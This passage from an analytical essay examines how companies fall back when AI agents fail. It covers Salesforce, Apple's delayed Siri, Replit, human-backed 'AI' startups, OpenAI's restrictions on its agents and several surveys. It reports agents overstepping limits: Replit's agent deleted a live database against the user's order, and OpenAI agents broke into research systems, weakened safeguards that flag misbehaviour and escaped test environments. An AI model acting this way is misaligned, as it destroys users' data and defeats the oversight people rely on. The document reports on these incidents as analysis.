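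An agent that follows fixed steps is weaker than one that can plan for itself, because it works in fewer situations. But it is probably safer than what Salesforce first promised, although the argument about weaker systems implies that it would be less safe. Salesforce weakened its product by restricting what the software may do, whereas a carmaker that goes from a driverless car to a supervised one may leave the software unchanged and add a person to catch its mistakes.

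Salesforce could also keep most of what it had built. The connections to customers' data are useful whether a model or a rule decides the next step. *Agentforce's Agent Script*, by ben Izzy, describes Salesforce engineers still developing Agent Script in May 2026. The workforce was harder to restore. Salesforce had cut 4,000 jobs before the change, according to Open Magazine's *Salesforce's AI Reality Check*, and fixed rules are a poor substitute for experienced employees when a customer has a problem that no rule covers.

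### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple promised autonomy in the iPhone, a product whose value hardly depended on it. In June 2024, Apple announced a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would understand a user's messages and calendar and carry out tasks across several apps. It advertised these abilities while selling new iPhones, then postponed them in March 2025 because they weren't ready.

The fallback value was very high, since an iPhone is still useful without the new Siri. Apple could keep selling phones with the old assistant, so it had little reason to release an unreliable agent with access to people's private messages, and waiting was probably safer.

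The advertising still shifted some of the risk to customers. Suppose a million people each paid $100 extra because they expected the new assistant within months. They would in effect have lent Apple $100 million without interest, and some would have replaced their phones before the assistant arrived. A good fallback can protect a product's maker from a failed promise more than it protects the buyer.

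### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to make any changes. He later recovered the data.

The agent had permission to change the live database, so the only safeguard was Lemkin's order, which a language model may not follow. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from the ones that customers rely on. It also worked on making backups easier to restore and on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

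These safeguards were ordinary practice in software engineering long before AI agents existed. Replit aimed its product at people who might not know they needed such safeguards, and the product was attractive partly because it spared them these details. The lack of separation would have been a nuisance with a professional programmer in charge, but a customer who couldn't read the code had no good way to supervise the agent.

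Restricting the agent took away little of its value. It can still write and test a program on a copy of the data, and a person only has to approve the release. The accident seems to have happened because Replit, a young company, released its product before adding protections that cost money and slowed users down. Replit doesn't seem to have been trying to save a failed investment, since it was growing and had nothing to write off.

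### People presented as software

Some firms have hidden the lack of autonomy by paying people to do the work. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. Prosecutors alleged that workers overseas completed them by hand, and that Saniger concealed this from investors and most employees.

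Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors by saying the system removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders still required human help.

In both cases, the fallback worked for customers, who usually got what they ordered. But it could ruin the business. If a firm earns $1 on each order and pays someone $2 to process it, every new customer increases its losses. The firm needs investors to cover those losses, and they may refuse if they learn that the software doesn't work. Managers therefore have a much stronger reason to hide the failure than they would if they only faced a write-off, because the company could close if investors found out.

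A company can use people behind an AI system without deceiving anyone. The vendor of a drive-through ordering system could tell restaurants what share of orders remote workers help with, and restaurants could decide whether the system was still worth the price. Secrecy also affects customers. Someone who thinks only software handles their purchase may share an address or card number they wouldn't knowingly give to a stranger in a call centre.

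McDonald's had a less dramatic failure with AI at its drive-throughs. It tried a system for three years and dropped it after mistakes that included an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets, according to Ivanova. The restaurants still had their kitchens and workers who could take orders without the system, so McDonald's could admit the test had failed and stay open.

### OpenAI restricts its own agents

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI had to reduce its agents' autonomy because of their new capabilities. On July 20, according to Help Net Security, it shut down the service that runs isolated software environments for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed paused for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI imposed further restrictions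 in August.

OpenAI's fallback was to continue the same research more slowly, with tighter limits and more monitoring. This was a good fallback because OpenAI still employed the researchers. But the researchers depend heavily on the agents. Asked a hypothetical question by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes. If OpenAI made such a trade, the next pause would set it back much more.

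OpenAI stopped training its newest models for two weeks despite being in a close race, which is evidence that it will sometimes accept a substantial setback for safety. It also had a self-interested reason to pause, because the agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI put more work into safety during the year as well, partly in response to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

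OpenAI's precautions were not enough. In October, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued it over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, and asked a court to require safeguards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules, which suggests he doesn't expect companies' incentives to be sufficient.

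This danger differs from the one in the argument about weaker systems. An agent that fails at most tasks probably can't break out of a test environment either. As agents improve, a firm has less need of a fallback for tasks they fail at and more need of one for when it has to switch them off.

### A forecast and several surveys

Individual cases can't show how common any of this is, and surveys of companies come mostly from firms that sell related products or services. Gartner, a research company that sells advice to technology buyers, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks (Gartner, 2025).

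Gartner's cancellation figure is a forecast, though people often quote it as a count, and its deadline is still a year away. The same announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees on how much their organisations had invested in agents. In that poll, 19% reported significant investments and 42% conservative ones, but those answers don't show how many projects will end. Gartner based its pessimism partly on what models could do in mid-2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

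Even if the forecast proves right, the cancellations may not be bad news. A company that runs ten cheap pilots and keeps the best five has cancelled half of its projects, which would be the right choice under Tewari's model. To judge the cancellations, we would need to know how much companies had spent before then and whether they had already laid off the people who used to do the work.

A Gartner survey from May and June 2025 gives a better indication of how many firms were betting on full autonomy. It covered 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight, while 75% were piloting or deploying agents of some kind, or had already done so. If the sample was random, the 15% is accurate to within about four percentage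 points. Most of these firms were choosing something close to a dual-use design, and some of the 15% had considered full autonomy without piloting or deploying it.

Only 19% of respondents had high or complete trust in their suppliers' protection against hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make. Just 7% strongly agreed that agents would replace workers within two to four years, and another 29% somewhat agreed.

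Gartner's newest survey is less reassuring. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether the technology had brought high or poor returns. Job cuts are therefore bad evidence that a company's agents work. Some firms may have cut staff because they expected the technology to succeed, which would leave them with a poor fallback if it didn't. But large companies cut jobs for many reasons, and the published results don't indicate whether the cuts came before or after the returns. Gartner concludes that companies should invest more in people who can guide autonomous systems, but it also sells advice on that subject.

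Buyers are often disappointed. In another Gartner survey, 45% of marketing technology leaders piloting or using agents thought suppliers' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Ivanova reports that a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI services, found that one AI project in four delivered the expected return. Neither result shows whether the products were unsafe.

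### Why three-quarters of firms have withdrawn an agent

In 2026, Sinch, whose platform businesses use to message and call customers, published findings from a survey it had commissioned of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries (ITPro, *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*). Sinch's *Early findings from 2,500+ enterprise leaders* reports that 62% had AI agents communicating with customers and that 74% had been forced to roll one back. The second figure can be higher because a company that shut down its only agent would count in the 74% but not in the 62%.

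According to TechRadar, the survey question was whether a company had rolled back or shut down at least one agent because of concerns about governance, meaning its rules and controls for AI. The answer depends heavily on how many agents a company has tried. If each agent has a 20% chance of being withdrawn, a company with one agent has a 20% chance of answering yes, and a company with six has a 74% chance. A result of 74% could therefore mean either that most agents fail or that four out of five stay in use.

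The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies with the most developed controls. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, Sinch's chief product officer explained that these companies notice problems sooner. That is plausible, but these companies may also run more agents. In the invented example, running seven or eight agents instead of six would be enough to explain the difference. To tell these explanations apart, Sinch would have to publish the share of agents that companies withdrew.

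The results also vary by region. Sinch reports that 63% of North American organisations had withdrawn an agent, compared with 83% in the Asia-Pacific region and 90% in France. French agents are unlikely to be that much worse than North American ones. Stricter enforcement of privacy law could explain part of the gap, and managers in different countries may also have understood "roll back" differently.

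Sinch found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than spending or controls did. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so the finding needs confirmation from a source without that commercial interest.

Whatever the true rate, a company that withdraws an agent has noticed a problem and decided that the agent isn't worth keeping as it is, rather than hiding the failure to protect past spending. Withdrawing software is also much easier than withdrawing a taxi, because a company that has kept its staff can go back to the old arrangement the same day. The survey is therefore some evidence that companies' incentives work, at least once they notice a problem.

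But customers had often met the problem first. Companies most often withdrew an agent because it had exposed customers' data, and in 16% of cases the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong. A company with strong incentives before launch would have tested for leaks and kept records good enough to trace them. Testing can't find everything, as a Gartner analyst pointed out when discussing the results, but the company fully controls what records it keeps.

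The reasons for withdrawal also suggest which harms companies respond to. A data leak can bring fines and bad publicity, so much of the harm falls on the company. If an agent's wrong answers mostly cost customers money and the company bears little of the loss, the company may keep the agent running, and the agent won't appear in a survey of rollbacks.

A company may pay for only a small share of the harm its chatbot causes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. It lost and had to give back $880, according to Ivanova. The airline rightly bore the cost, but only because the customer was willing to fight over $880. If 100 customers had received the same answer and 99 had let it go, the airline would have paid for 1% of the harm.
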